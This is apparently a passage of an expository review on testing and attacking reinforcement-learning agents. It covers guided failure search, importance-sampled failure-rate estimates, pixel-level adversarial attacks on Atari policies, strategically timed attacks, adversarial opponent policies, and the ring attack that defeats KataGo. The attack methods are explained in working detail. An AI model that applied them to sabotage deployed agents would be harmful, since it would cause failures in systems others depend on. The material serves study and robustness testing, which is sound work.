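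An easier method is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures during training. This helped with the humanoid, where it took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. But it found none for one of the five agents, which had learned to handle all the conditions that once made it fail. That agent still failed under new conditions. The method was useless for the car because the team had trained it on harder tracks with sharper turns. This training cut the car's crash rate roughly twentyfold, but fewer than 20 of the tracks on which it had crashed in training could come up in the test distribution.

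### From failures found to a failure rate

Finding a crash in five episodes is poor evidence of how often the car will crash in use, because the tester chose the worst tracks. A company deciding whether to sell the car needs the failure rate on ordinary tracks. Uesato and colleagues show how to use importance sampling to estimate this rate from deliberately difficult tests.

Let P(x) be the probability that setting x comes up in use, and let f(x) be the probability that the agent fails there. The failure rate is p = Σ P(x) f(x), summed over all settings. The tester draws n settings from some other distribution Q, which favours dangerous ones, and records cᵢ = 1 if the agent fails on the i-th and cᵢ = 0 if it does not. To correct for the choice of settings, the tester gives each failure a weight:

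estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) cᵢ, where w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

If Q makes a setting ten times as common as it would be in use, each failure in that setting counts as a tenth of a failure. The weighted failure rate is on average exactly p, for any Q that can produce every setting in which the agent could fail.

Although every such Q is right on average, some give far noisier estimates than others. The variance of one weighted result is E[(wc)²] − p², and p is fixed, so the best Q is the one that makes E[(wc)²] smallest. Since c is either 0 or 1, c² equals c, and its expected value in setting x is f(x). Therefore

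E[(wc)²] = Σ Q(x) × (P(x)/Q(x))² × f(x) = Σ P(x)² f(x) / Q(x)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that (Σ ab)² is at most Σ a² × Σ b² for any two lists of numbers a and b. Take a = P(x)√f(x) / √Q(x) and b = √Q(x). Because the probabilities in Q add up to 1, Σ b² = 1, and the inequality becomes

(Σ P(x)√f(x))² ≤ Σ P(x)² f(x) / Q(x)

The left side doesn't depend on Q, so no choice of Q can make the right side smaller than the left. The two sides are equal when a is proportional to b, which happens when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x). The tester should therefore weight P(x) for each setting by the square root of that setting's failure probability.

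Suppose that 99% of mazes are ordinary and an agent fails in them once in 10,000 attempts. The other 1% are awkward, and the agent fails in those one time in four. Its true failure rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.25, or about 0.0026.

The square roots of the two failure probabilities are 0.01 and 0.5. Multiplying each by that type's share of mazes gives 0.0099 and 0.005, so the tester should spend about 66% of the tests on ordinary mazes and 34% on awkward ones. A failure in an awkward maze then gets a weight of 0.01/0.336, or about 0.03, and a failure in an ordinary one about 1.5. In 1,000 tests, the tester can expect about 84 failures in awkward mazes and most likely none in ordinary ones. The estimate would be 84 × 0.03 / 1,000, or about 0.0025.

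Random testing would produce only two or three failures in 1,000 tests, so its estimate of the failure rate would have a standard error of about 0.0016, more than half the rate. With the better choice of mazes, the standard error is about 0.0005. Random testing would need about 12 times as many tests to match that.

Favouring mazes in proportion to f(x) itself would gain nothing here, though it may seem more natural. Substituting Q(x) = P(x) f(x) / p into the formula for E[(wc)²] gives p, the same value as under random testing. The tester would spend 96% of the tests on awkward mazes, and a failure in an ordinary maze would be unlikely but would count as 26.

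In practice nobody knows f, so Uesato and colleagues use the predictor's estimate instead. They draw a setting from P, keep it with probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and otherwise draw again. If the predictor is off by a constant factor, such as doubling every risk, the error cancels out of the final calculation.

They then measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. The car took 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 without it, and the humanoid took 15,000 with it and 510,000 without. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding one failure, because a rate estimate has to account for every kind of failure, not just the easiest to find.

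The estimates can also help a developer choose which version of an agent to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at regular intervals during training. Random testing found no falls for 36 of them, even with more episodes than training had used, so it could not rank those 36. Choosing by the predictor-guided estimates gave a version over three times as reliable as choosing by random testing. Reliability rose and fell during training, even though average return usually climbs fairly steadily, so the latest version was not the safest. One would expect this if failures are too rare in training for the agent to learn much from them.

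### When the final agent fails in new ways

The method depends on the final agent failing in ways similar to earlier versions of it, and Uesato and colleagues accept that the method is inadequate if the failures look nothing alike.

In the maze example, suppose that late in training the agent develops a new weakness in another 1% of mazes, where it also fails one time in four, but the predictor still rates these mazes as ordinary. The true failure rate would then be about 0.0051. The tester would run about seven of every 1,000 tests in the newly dangerous mazes. In about 19% of 1,000-test evaluations, no failures would occur there, and the tester would report roughly half the true rate. Random testing with the same number of tests would miss the new weakness about 8% of the time. The tester's estimate would still be right on average, but only because a few evaluations would produce figures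 that are much too high.

Searching for a single failure is even more vulnerable to this problem, because the search always runs the condition with the highest predicted risk. It would keep selecting the old awkward mazes and might never test the new ones.

Uesato and colleagues offer some protection against errors in the predictor. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer error. For the humanoid, they designed the predictor to assign higher risk to poses unlike any in its training data. A tester can also split the effort equally between guided and random tests, and use the random result if it includes several failures. This takes at most twice as long as random testing alone.

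The assumption seems to have held in both simulators. If the predictor had badly underrated an important group of failures, the guided estimates would have been much noisier. But the team could check the estimates only against the true failure rates, which they obtained from 5 million random episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. Nobody could do that with a real car, so a developer using the method there would have to accept more of it without checking.

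### Football positions and edited photographs

Another weakness of searching for the lowest return is that the search may find settings in which no agent could succeed, such as the maze with no exit. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* instead searches for high regret, the difference between the return of the best possible policy and that of the agent. In an impossible maze both fail, so the regret is zero.

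The thesis applies this idea to TiZero, an agent trained for 45 days to play simulated eleven-a-side football, which had beaten earlier agents by a wide margin. Since nobody knows the best possible policy, the search uses 51 stand-ins for it: 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple bots included with the game. It looks for starting positions from which one of them does better against TiZero than TiZero does against a copy of itself. A position is not hopeless if a weaker team can score from it, even when TiZero cannot.

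A starting position consists of the coordinates of the ball and 20 players. The search divides the pitch into 160 cells. For each stand-in and each cell, it saves the position with the highest regret found so far with the ball in that cell. It repeatedly takes a saved position, shifts the players and ball slightly at random, and plays it out for 128 steps. The new position replaces the one saved for its cell if it has higher regret. The result is a map of weaknesses across the whole pitch, which is more useful to a developer than many versions of the same mistake.

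From random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the stand-ins on average. In about 90% of the positions that the search saved, a stand-in did better than TiZero, and in about 70% a stand-in scored against TiZero. TiZero misplayed the offside rule, was ineffective near the opponent's goal and scored own goals. A version of the search that drew every new position from scratch did about as well at first but then fell behind, so the positions where TiZero plays badly appear to lie near each other.

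The percentages probably overstate the search's success a little. Chance plays a large part in the simulated football, and each regret score averages only four repetitions. When an algorithm keeps the highest of many noisy scores, some will be high through luck. The own goals and offside errors are more persuasive, because a viewer can recognise them as mistakes without the scores.

All these searches run the agent thousands of times, which is feasible in a simulator but very expensive with a physical robot. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures without running the robot in the new conditions. One of their robot arms, trained on more than 3,000 human demonstrations, picked up and placed objects successfully about 65% of the time. Surprisingly, raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut this to about 10%, while a person standing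 unusually close made little difference.

Their method starts with photographs from the robot's cameras in ordinary conditions. An image-editing model alters them as instructed, for instance by adding a person near the table, and a second model discards edits that don't match the instruction. The robot's own network turns each edited photograph into a list of numbers, and the method measures how far this list is from those for familiar scenes. A photograph counts as an anomaly if the distance exceeds a threshold, which the team set so that the share of anomalies among ordinary photographs equalled the robot's failure rate in ordinary conditions, about 35%. The predicted success rate in a new condition is the share of its edited photographs that are not anomalies.

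Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions with more than 500 trials on real robots, covering two policies and twelve conditions. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. An error of 19 points is far too large for certifying that a robot is safe, but the method correctly ranked the table's height as much more harmful than the bystander. When the team collected new demonstrations in the three conditions with the worst predictions and continued training, success there rose two- to sevenfold. It also rose two- to fivefold in conditions for which they had collected no new demonstrations. The sevenfold increase must have started from a success rate below 15%.

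The method is less of a search than the others, because people still choose which conditions to try. It also assumes that failures are more likely in unfamiliar conditions. A robot that fetches the soup when asked for the tomato sauce fails in a scene that looks normal, so comparing photographs would not reveal the problem.

Kenton and colleagues looked for warning signs while the agent was acting. They trained five agents separately on a simplified CoinRun with lava pits and had each estimate the reward still to come. When the agents had trained on only ten levels, disagreement among their estimates helped predict a fall into the lava one step ahead. It helped less when predicting ten steps ahead or when the agents had trained on more levels. A warning one step ahead may be too late, because an agent that has jumped towards the lava can't change course in mid-air.

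### The same search with a different allowed set

Worst-case testing grew partly out of research on adversarial examples, which began with image classifiers. In an example from Kohli and colleagues, a classifier is more than 99% confident that a photograph shows a three-toed sloth. After a carefully calculated change of less than 1% to each pixel, the classifier is more than 99% confident that it shows a race car.

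Both kinds of research look for the input that maximises a model's loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. They differ in which inputs they allow:

adversarial example: max loss(x + δ), over all changes δ smaller than some limit

worst-case testing: max loss(x), over all settings x in the allowed set X

The first search starts from a real image and adds something a camera would be unlikely to record. The second does not alter the agent's observations but chooses among complete, valid settings, such as a maze the generator could have produced or a track the car could have encountered. An opponent who trains to beat one particular agent does a related search over moves.

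Small changes to an image are convenient because they leave the right answer as it was. A slightly altered photograph of a sloth still shows a sloth, so a classifier that labels it as something else must be wrong. With larger changes, a person has to decide what each image shows. Uesato and colleagues point out that simulators remove this difficulty, because a simulated car either hits the wall or does not. They also note that many researchers had come to doubt the practical value of resisting tiny changes to pixels, and they hoped that simulated agents would be a better subject to study.

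In both fields, a search can miss failures that exist. Kohli and colleagues report that many image classifiers seemed robust under weak attacks but got almost nothing right under stronger ones. Likewise, if a tester looks for mazes where an agent fails and finds none, the agent may be safe or the search may have been poor.

Making random failures rarer does not make them proportionally harder to find on purpose. *adversarial attacks and optimal control*, a forum post, offers an intuition for this from the theory of rare events. It measures the difficulty of an attack by the surprise, or negative log probability, of the most likely route to disaster. Making an accident a thousand times rarer, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, only doubles the surprise. The results of Uesato and colleagues fit this loosely. Their humanoid failed about 110 times less often than their car, yet the guided search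 needed fewer than seven times as many episodes to find a failure. This may be partly coincidence, because the two tasks are so different.

Only a proof could show that no failures remain. cleverhans' *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017) argued early on that testing was enough to expose the flaws of models that broke so easily, but that guaranteeing security would require verification over all the inputs an attacker might use. Kohli and colleagues describe one way to verify image classifiers. They pass a whole range of possible images through the network at once and calculate, layer by layer, limits within which every output must lie. If all the outputs within those limits are correct, no image in the range can fool the network. The limits are often too loose to be conclusive, and the researchers' results were for small images. For an agent in a maze, a proof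 would also have to cover how the maze responds to each action over hundreds of steps.

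## Adversarial inputs and opponents that make strong agents fail

A car maker who searches for dangerous tracks is trying to find failures before they happen by chance, but an attacker can cause worse failures than chance would. Companies usually train a policy, test it and then freeze it, so anyone who obtains a copy can practise against it for as long as they like. Because a frozen policy doesn't learn from its losses, the same trick can keep working, whereas a human player who lost to it twice would look out for it the third time.

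Researchers who treat agents as a security problem judge an agent by how well it performs against an attacker who has studied it. They consider good results against ordinary opponents weak evidence of reliability, because those opponents aren't looking for the agent's weak points. In the earliest experiments, attackers could alter the image that reached the agent. Later experiments were more convincing because the attackers could only play the game.

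### Changing what the agent observes

Small, calculated changes to a photograph can make an image classifier mistake a sloth for a race car. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such changes also fool agents that play Atari games.

They used the fast gradient sign method, which is easiest to understand for a linear function. Such a function multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε and wants to raise the output. The best attack adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. The output then rises by

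ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The Atari agents received four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. If every weight had size 0.1, changing each number by ε = 0.001 in the direction that raises the output would raise it by about 2.8. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the output by about 0.017, which is 168 times less. An agent can therefore cope well with random noise and still be very sensitive to changes calculated to alter its output.

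A neural network isn't linear, but it often behaves almost as if it were when its inputs change only slightly. The attacker picks a loss J and computes its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises with each input. The altered observation is

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the original observation, θ stands for the network's weights and y for the probabilities it gives to the possible actions. For a classifier, J measures the distance from the correct label. An Atari image has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the agent's favourite action was the right one and took J to be −log of its probability. The attack then makes that action less likely. This makes sense only if the agent plays well, and the team attacked only its best-performing agents.

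The agents had learned Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest or Space Invaders with one of three training algorithms. In many cases, an ε of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. No person could see a change this small. It is about a quarter of one of the 256 brightness steps in a standard image file, so saving the altered image in such a file would erase the attack. The attacker also had to change numbers inside the computer, between the screen and the network, and someone who can do that can probably do plenty of other damage.

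Concentrating the same total change on a few pixels did even more harm. In Pong, this attack drew a false ball below the real one. The agent missed the real ball, whereas a person would at least have noticed that there were two.

The attacker didn't always need access to the victim's network. Changes that Huang and colleagues calculated for one agent often harmed another trained on the same game, even one trained with a different algorithm, though the effect was smaller. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), an independent study from around the same time, also found that very small changes easily fool such agents.

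### Waiting for the moment that matters

An attacker who alters a quarter of the photographs given to a classifier can corrupt at most a quarter of its labels. An agent is more vulnerable because each action affects the situations it faces next. In Pong, the paddle's position hardly matters while the ball is moving away, but one wrong move just before the ball arrives loses the point. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of attacks on machine learning, describes a strategically timed attack as one made only at such moments.

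*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) introduced this attack and tested it on five Atari games. Altering the observations at 25% of time steps was enough to reduce the agents' scores significantly. The paper also describes a second attack, which lures an agent to a state the attacker chooses. This attack predicts future images, plans a series of actions that leads to that state, and alters the observations so that the agent takes those actions. In three of the five games, it succeeded over 70% of the time within 40 steps.

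*When Actions Disappear* (2026) suggests how much the timing of an attack matters. In a simplified form of poker, an adversary removes some of the agent's legal actions before the agent chooses. Random removal lowered the agent's average payoff from −0.13 to −0.89, while removal by a trained adversary lowered it to −1.89, a drop 2.3 times as large. Unlike an opponent at a real table, this adversary knows everything the agent knows, including its cards, and can change the rules during a hand.

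### Opponents that barely play

Most attackers can't edit another agent's observations. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out that other drivers can affect what a self-driving car's camera records only by driving, and can't make a building disappear. The team therefore let the attacker control only an opponent's body.

Two simulated robots played against each other in several games. In one, a runner tried to cross a line while a blocker tried to stop it. The others were a penalty shootout and sumo wrestling. Each robot observed its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. Another team had trained the victims by self-play, which here meant practice against older versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps.

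Gleave and colleagues froze a trained victim agent and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim. Because the victim no longer changed, the adversary could treat it as part of the environment and learn by ordinary trial and error. The adversary had no access to the victim's network and received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

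In the running game, the adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without touching it. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

To find out why, the team blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. As one would expect, the runner's losses against a normal blocker rose, from 47% to 78%. But the blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversary. Extra information never makes an ideal reasoner worse off on average, so the runner that could see its opponent was responding badly to what it observed.

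Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain these falls. Blockers that lay limp or moved at random must also have been unfamiliar, yet they won less than 1% of running games. The adversary caused the most unusual activity inside the victims' networks, but a randomly moving opponent came close. The adversary must therefore have found postures that were harmful for a more specific reason. In the penalty shootout, by contrast, limp and random opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so some of those victims coped poorly with any unfamiliar opponent.

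The sumo results were weaker. A wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the adversary couldn't lie down and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than normal opponents did. Adversaries also did much worse when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions through which to influence the victim, 15 instead of 24. Four legs may also make a robot harder to topple.

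Game theory has a measure of this weakness for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let u(α, π) be the average result of an opponent α against the agent π, and let v be the opponent's average result when both sides play perfectly. Then

exploitability of π = max u(α, π) − v, over all opponents α

Nobody can test an agent against every opponent in a complicated game, but each trained opponent gives a lower limit on the agent's exploitability. An idealised form of self-play eventually reaches an exploitability of zero, so many people hoped that practical self-play would produce robust agents. The runner's collapse shows that it had not produced a robust agent in that case.

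Self-play may still be better than the alternatives. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) routinely tests agents with the same attack. It freezes each agent, trains an opponent against it until the opponent stops improving, and reports the opponent's success rate. An agent that had trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all the agents that had trained in two-player games.

Outside zero-sum games, testing an agent against an adversary can mislead, because a partner can ruin a joint task by refusing to take part. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), players earn rewards by collecting coins. Ordinary adversaries reduced every victim's reward to zero by collecting none, which reveals nothing about the victim. An adversary restricted to rational behaviour showed that one agent relied on players always moving round each other clockwise.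 That agent earned 240 in self-play and 4.6 with the adversary.

An adversary may not need to take part in a task to make a strong agent fail at it. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders that neither fight nor help. In four battle tasks from the video game StarCraft II, the bystanders cut the victims' win rates from at least 95% to at most 10%. In simulated driving, success fell from 100% to 12% on a highway and from 72% to 28% at an intersection. The driving results are weaker evidence of blunders because the attackers may simply have blocked the road. They controlled three of the eight cars on the highway and three of the six at the intersection, and the method can reward them for causing delay.

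### Two meaningless stones

The simulated runners and wrestlers were well below human level, so Go is a much better test of whether really strong agents fail like this. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) looked for Go positions in which adding one or two pointless stones leads a strong program to a terrible move.

Lan and colleagues used KataGo with 800 visits to judge whether an added stone was "pointless" and the program's next move "terrible". A stone was pointless if it lay in territory that already belonged to one player and changed the estimated chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points. A move was terrible if it lowered the program's chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. The program also had to have chosen a good move in the original position, and that move had to still be good after the stone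 was added. Because KataGo could also be fooled, the team made it evaluate that original move.

The tests covered four programs, including KataGo, and 99 games between professionals, programs or both. Without search, each program had at least one vulnerable position in 92% or more of the games. KataGo with 50 visits chose a losing move in 68% of 19 games when the attack could add two stones, and in 21% when it could add only one. A game counts towards these percentages if it has even one vulnerable position, and there were about 600,000 altered positions to search per game, so the share of positions that are vulnerable must be far smaller.

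Three amateur players then checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and accepted the rest after longer thought and discussion. They recognised every bad move by a program without search as a mistake, but only 70% of those by programs that searched. The paper's summary states that 90% of the examples produced an obviously inferior move, which is too high for the programs people would actually play against. The amateurs were given the correct move as a hint, so recognising a mistake doesn't show that they would have avoided it.

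Wang and colleagues raise a different objection, that KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, so the extra stones made it look as if KataGo had just chosen to waste a move. Lan and colleagues' own results suggest that this mattered. When they averaged the network's recommendations over two different orders of the latest moves, the success of the one-stone attack on KataGo without search fell from 84% to 58%. The attack still worked more than half the time, so the recent moves are only part of the explanation.

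Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to steer a real game towards the positions they found. A player who wants to beat KataGo using one needs to reach it through legal moves while KataGo chooses its own.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang and colleagues solved this problem by training an adversary that plays ordinary games from the first move. They adapted the method used to train both KataGo and DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, in which a program plays itself and learns from both sides' moves. Their adversary instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns.

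The adversary also needed a different search method. In self-play, a program planning ahead can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies, because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary instead ran KataGo's network on each imagined position and sampled a reply from the output. This let it plan for moves that KataGo would make but a good player never would.

The adversary began with random weights and would have lost every game against the full KataGo, so it trained first against early, weak versions and moved to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games. After it reached the strongest version, the team gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary's network was much smaller, with 6 blocks of layers compared to KataGo's 40.

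The first adversary won by exploiting the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, but the computer rules in these games count most stones still on the board. The adversary left a few dead stones in KataGo's territory. With an estimated chance of winning above 99.5%, KataGo passed without capturing them. The adversary then passed too and won the count. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

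Lan and colleagues objected that KataGo would have won under realistic scoring. Wang and colleagues answered that KataGo had trained under the rules they used and was set to play by them. Both points are fair, but misreading the board would be a much more interesting failure than misreading a scoring rule. Wang's team then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, which won by capturing stones.

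With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The second adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games, even without the ban on passing. If the players alternate colours, perfect play would give each side half the games, so KataGo's exploitability at this setting was at least about 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but only to 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

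The attack took substantial computation, which Wang and colleagues estimated at 14% of the amount used to train KataGo. Much of it was used to run KataGo's own search. The adversary played about a million games in training, fewer than 2% of the number KataGo had trained on.

### The ring

The adversary first builds a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. Once the adversary has filled every empty point next to the ring, it captures the whole ring.

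KataGo usually has many chances to save the ring, but its estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change much more gradually, so a neural network can evaluate these positions better than KataGo's does.

Wang and colleagues have good evidence that the ring shape itself causes the error. They made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with a complete ring in one position and a broken ring in the other. The change did not affect the best moves or which groups could survive, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Inside the network, the difference appeared mainly in a few channels of the 26th layer. Also, the adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12 lines, the sizes on which it built rings.

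David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that such networks have trouble judging a group that loops round and connects to itself. Normal games contain few loops, so a network could learn a way of judging groups that works for almost every shape except a ring, and self-play would seldom penalise it. The failure would then be another example of a learned rule that works only on inputs like those in training.

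### People who beat the adversary, and one who copied it

The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and a public version that played over 2,300 games on an online server earned a novice rank of about 17 kyu. So KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Some researchers had expected such cycles to fade as players become more skilled.

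This comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary, because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves when it played people. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human opponents would have helped much.

With the same handicap, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

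Pelrine, the team's expert player, did far better. After learning the method from the adversary's games, Pelrine played without computer assistance and won 14 of 15 games on the online server against a KataGo program unconnected to the team. Pelrine also beat that program after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. KataGo and Leela Zero lost to Pelrine even with 100,000 visits per move. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, ring attacks also work against the programs Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. The site argues that a shared weakness is more likely than a separate one in each program.

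Pelrine's games are the best evidence that such attacks can work without special access. Pelrine needed neither the victims' weights nor their networks' outputs, only a strategy simple enough for a person to learn. Finding that strategy, however, took about a million training games against copies of KataGo. Players had been using KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

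### Strong play and extensive access

KataGo remains far stronger than any person in normal play. In the 2026 match against Shin Jin-seo, KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that Shin lost the first game despite a two-stone head start. That head start is worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and Shin played to protect this lead in the second game and won by 4.5 points. An amateur who had learned the ring attack could have beaten the 2022 version without a head start. KataGo's developers have since trained it on ring positions, with mixed results.

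It is less clear how far the finding extends beyond Go. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They cite another team that used a similar method against a copy of AlphaZero, winning 90% of Go games when the copy played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, also found failures in AlphaZero's networks that its search hides. The problem is therefore unlikely to be specific to KataGo, but these results come from board games and closely related programs.

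Gleave and colleagues could also run as many practice games as they liked, as could Wang and colleagues. Someone attacking a commercial agent may have to pay for every attempt, and the company may notice a customer who loses in the same strange way thousands of times. In all the experiments with trained opponents, the victim stayed fixed while the attacker learned, so the experiments don't show how an attacker would fare against a company that changes its agent in response.

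## The view that broader training and more computation will remove most blunders

During training, KataGo rarely encountered ring-shaped groups, and the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues encountered coins only at the end of a level. Optimistic researchers attribute most blunders to gaps in experience like these. They expect these gaps to close with more varied training, larger networks that can learn from it, and more computation before each action. Developers pursue all three anyway to raise average scores, so if the optimists are right, most blunders will disappear without anyone having to look for them one at a time.

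More varied training should help, by the same arithmetic that explains why random tests miss rare failures. If a shortcut works in a share q of all possible levels, the chance that it works in every one of n randomly chosen training levels is qⁿ. A shortcut that works in 99% of levels has a 37% chance of working in all of 100 training levels, but only a 0.004% chance of working in all of 1,000. Each failure lowers the agent's reward, which pushes training towards a more general rule.

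By the same formula, variety should help least when a shortcut almost always works. A shortcut that works in 99.99% of levels still has a 37% chance of working in every one of 10,000 levels. If the coin is always at the end, running to the end always reaches it, so even the 100,000 training levels that Langosco and colleagues used gave their agents no reason to look for the coin instead.

### More levels and larger networks

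Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun to measure how much variety an agent needs in training, and reported the results in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply. Every agent practised for 256 million time steps and then played new levels from the same generator. The table shows the percentage of levels that two kinds of network solved.

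| Training levels | Smaller network, training levels | Smaller network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The larger network's score on its training levels starts 33 points above its score on new levels. With more training levels, the training score barely changes, while the score on new levels rises steeply and comes within two points of it at 4,000 levels. The smaller network's score on new levels also rises, but its training score drops by ten points, presumably because it can't memorise thousands of levels, and the gap at 4,000 levels is still 12 points.

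An agent that does as well in new levels as in training can still fail. When trained on unlimited levels, the larger network failed in 1.7% of new levels and about as often in training. Increasing the number of training levels from 1,000 to 4,000 cut its failures on new levels from 15% to 4%, but increasing it from 4,000 to 16,000 cut them only to 2.2%. Longer training might have removed some of the remaining failures.

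Some tasks need far more variety. In a maze game where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, the gap between performance on training mazes and new ones was still 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes and closed at about 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered across each level, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. Agents trained on unlimited levels scored about 16 on both, higher than the first group scored even on its own training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think easy levels taught the agents skills that they then used in harder ones.

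The team also tried to make agents trained on only 500 levels generalise better. Covering random patches of the screen with coloured rectangles helped, as did penalising large weights in the network. Making the agent act more randomly during training helped more than either. Randomness throughout training seems to make memorising harder, although Zhang and colleagues had found that randomness during testing does not expose memorisation. Combining the other remedies added little, perhaps because they address the same causes.

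A second study, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), extended the experiment to sixteen video games that generate their own levels, a set it called Procgen. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. Doubling and quadrupling the number of channels in each layer of the network, which multiplies its weights by about four and sixteen, improved performance on new levels and sped up learning.

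One Procgen experiment shows that a score can be very misleading when training lacks variety. The agents played the same levels in a fixed order, restarting from the first level whenever they failed, much as in a classic Atari game. In most games they became competent at the first several levels. When the team shuffled the order and added other levels, it found that the agents had learned almost nothing general.

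Procgen became a standard test. A 2020 competition, described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), added four games that entrants could not see in advance. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reported that leading algorithms still did significantly worse on new levels than on training levels in all sixteen original games. This suggests that better algorithms had not made up for the shortage of training levels. It isn't evidence against training on more varied levels, because the usual protocol allows only 200 or 500 of them.

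### Randomised simulators

Robot researchers developed a similar method called domain randomization. A robot can practise cheaply in a simulator, but no simulator matches the real world exactly. Trainers therefore randomly vary the simulator's textures, lighting and camera position, and sometimes friction and the weight of objects. If the range is wide enough, the real world should be like one more variation. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained this way. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, although its training images had deliberately unrealistic textures.

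In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), an OpenAI team used an algorithm to widen the ranges as the policy improved. The policy trained only in simulation but could turn a real cube to its solution, although it succeeded on the hardest scrambles only about a fifth of the time. People still had to decide which properties to randomise. That choice matters, as Fei and colleagues found when 20,000 varied recordings nearly eliminated their robot arms' problems with moved cameras but hardly helped with altered starting poses.

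Since then, many developers have moved from varying one game or simulator to training a single large model on very broad data. Such a model may have been trained on something similar to almost any task, so researchers have to design new tasks to test how it performs on unfamiliar ones.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of this kind. It consists of small turn-based games with no stated rules or goal. The player has to explore, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The games require no language and no outside knowledge beyond basic notions that people share. In trials, people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

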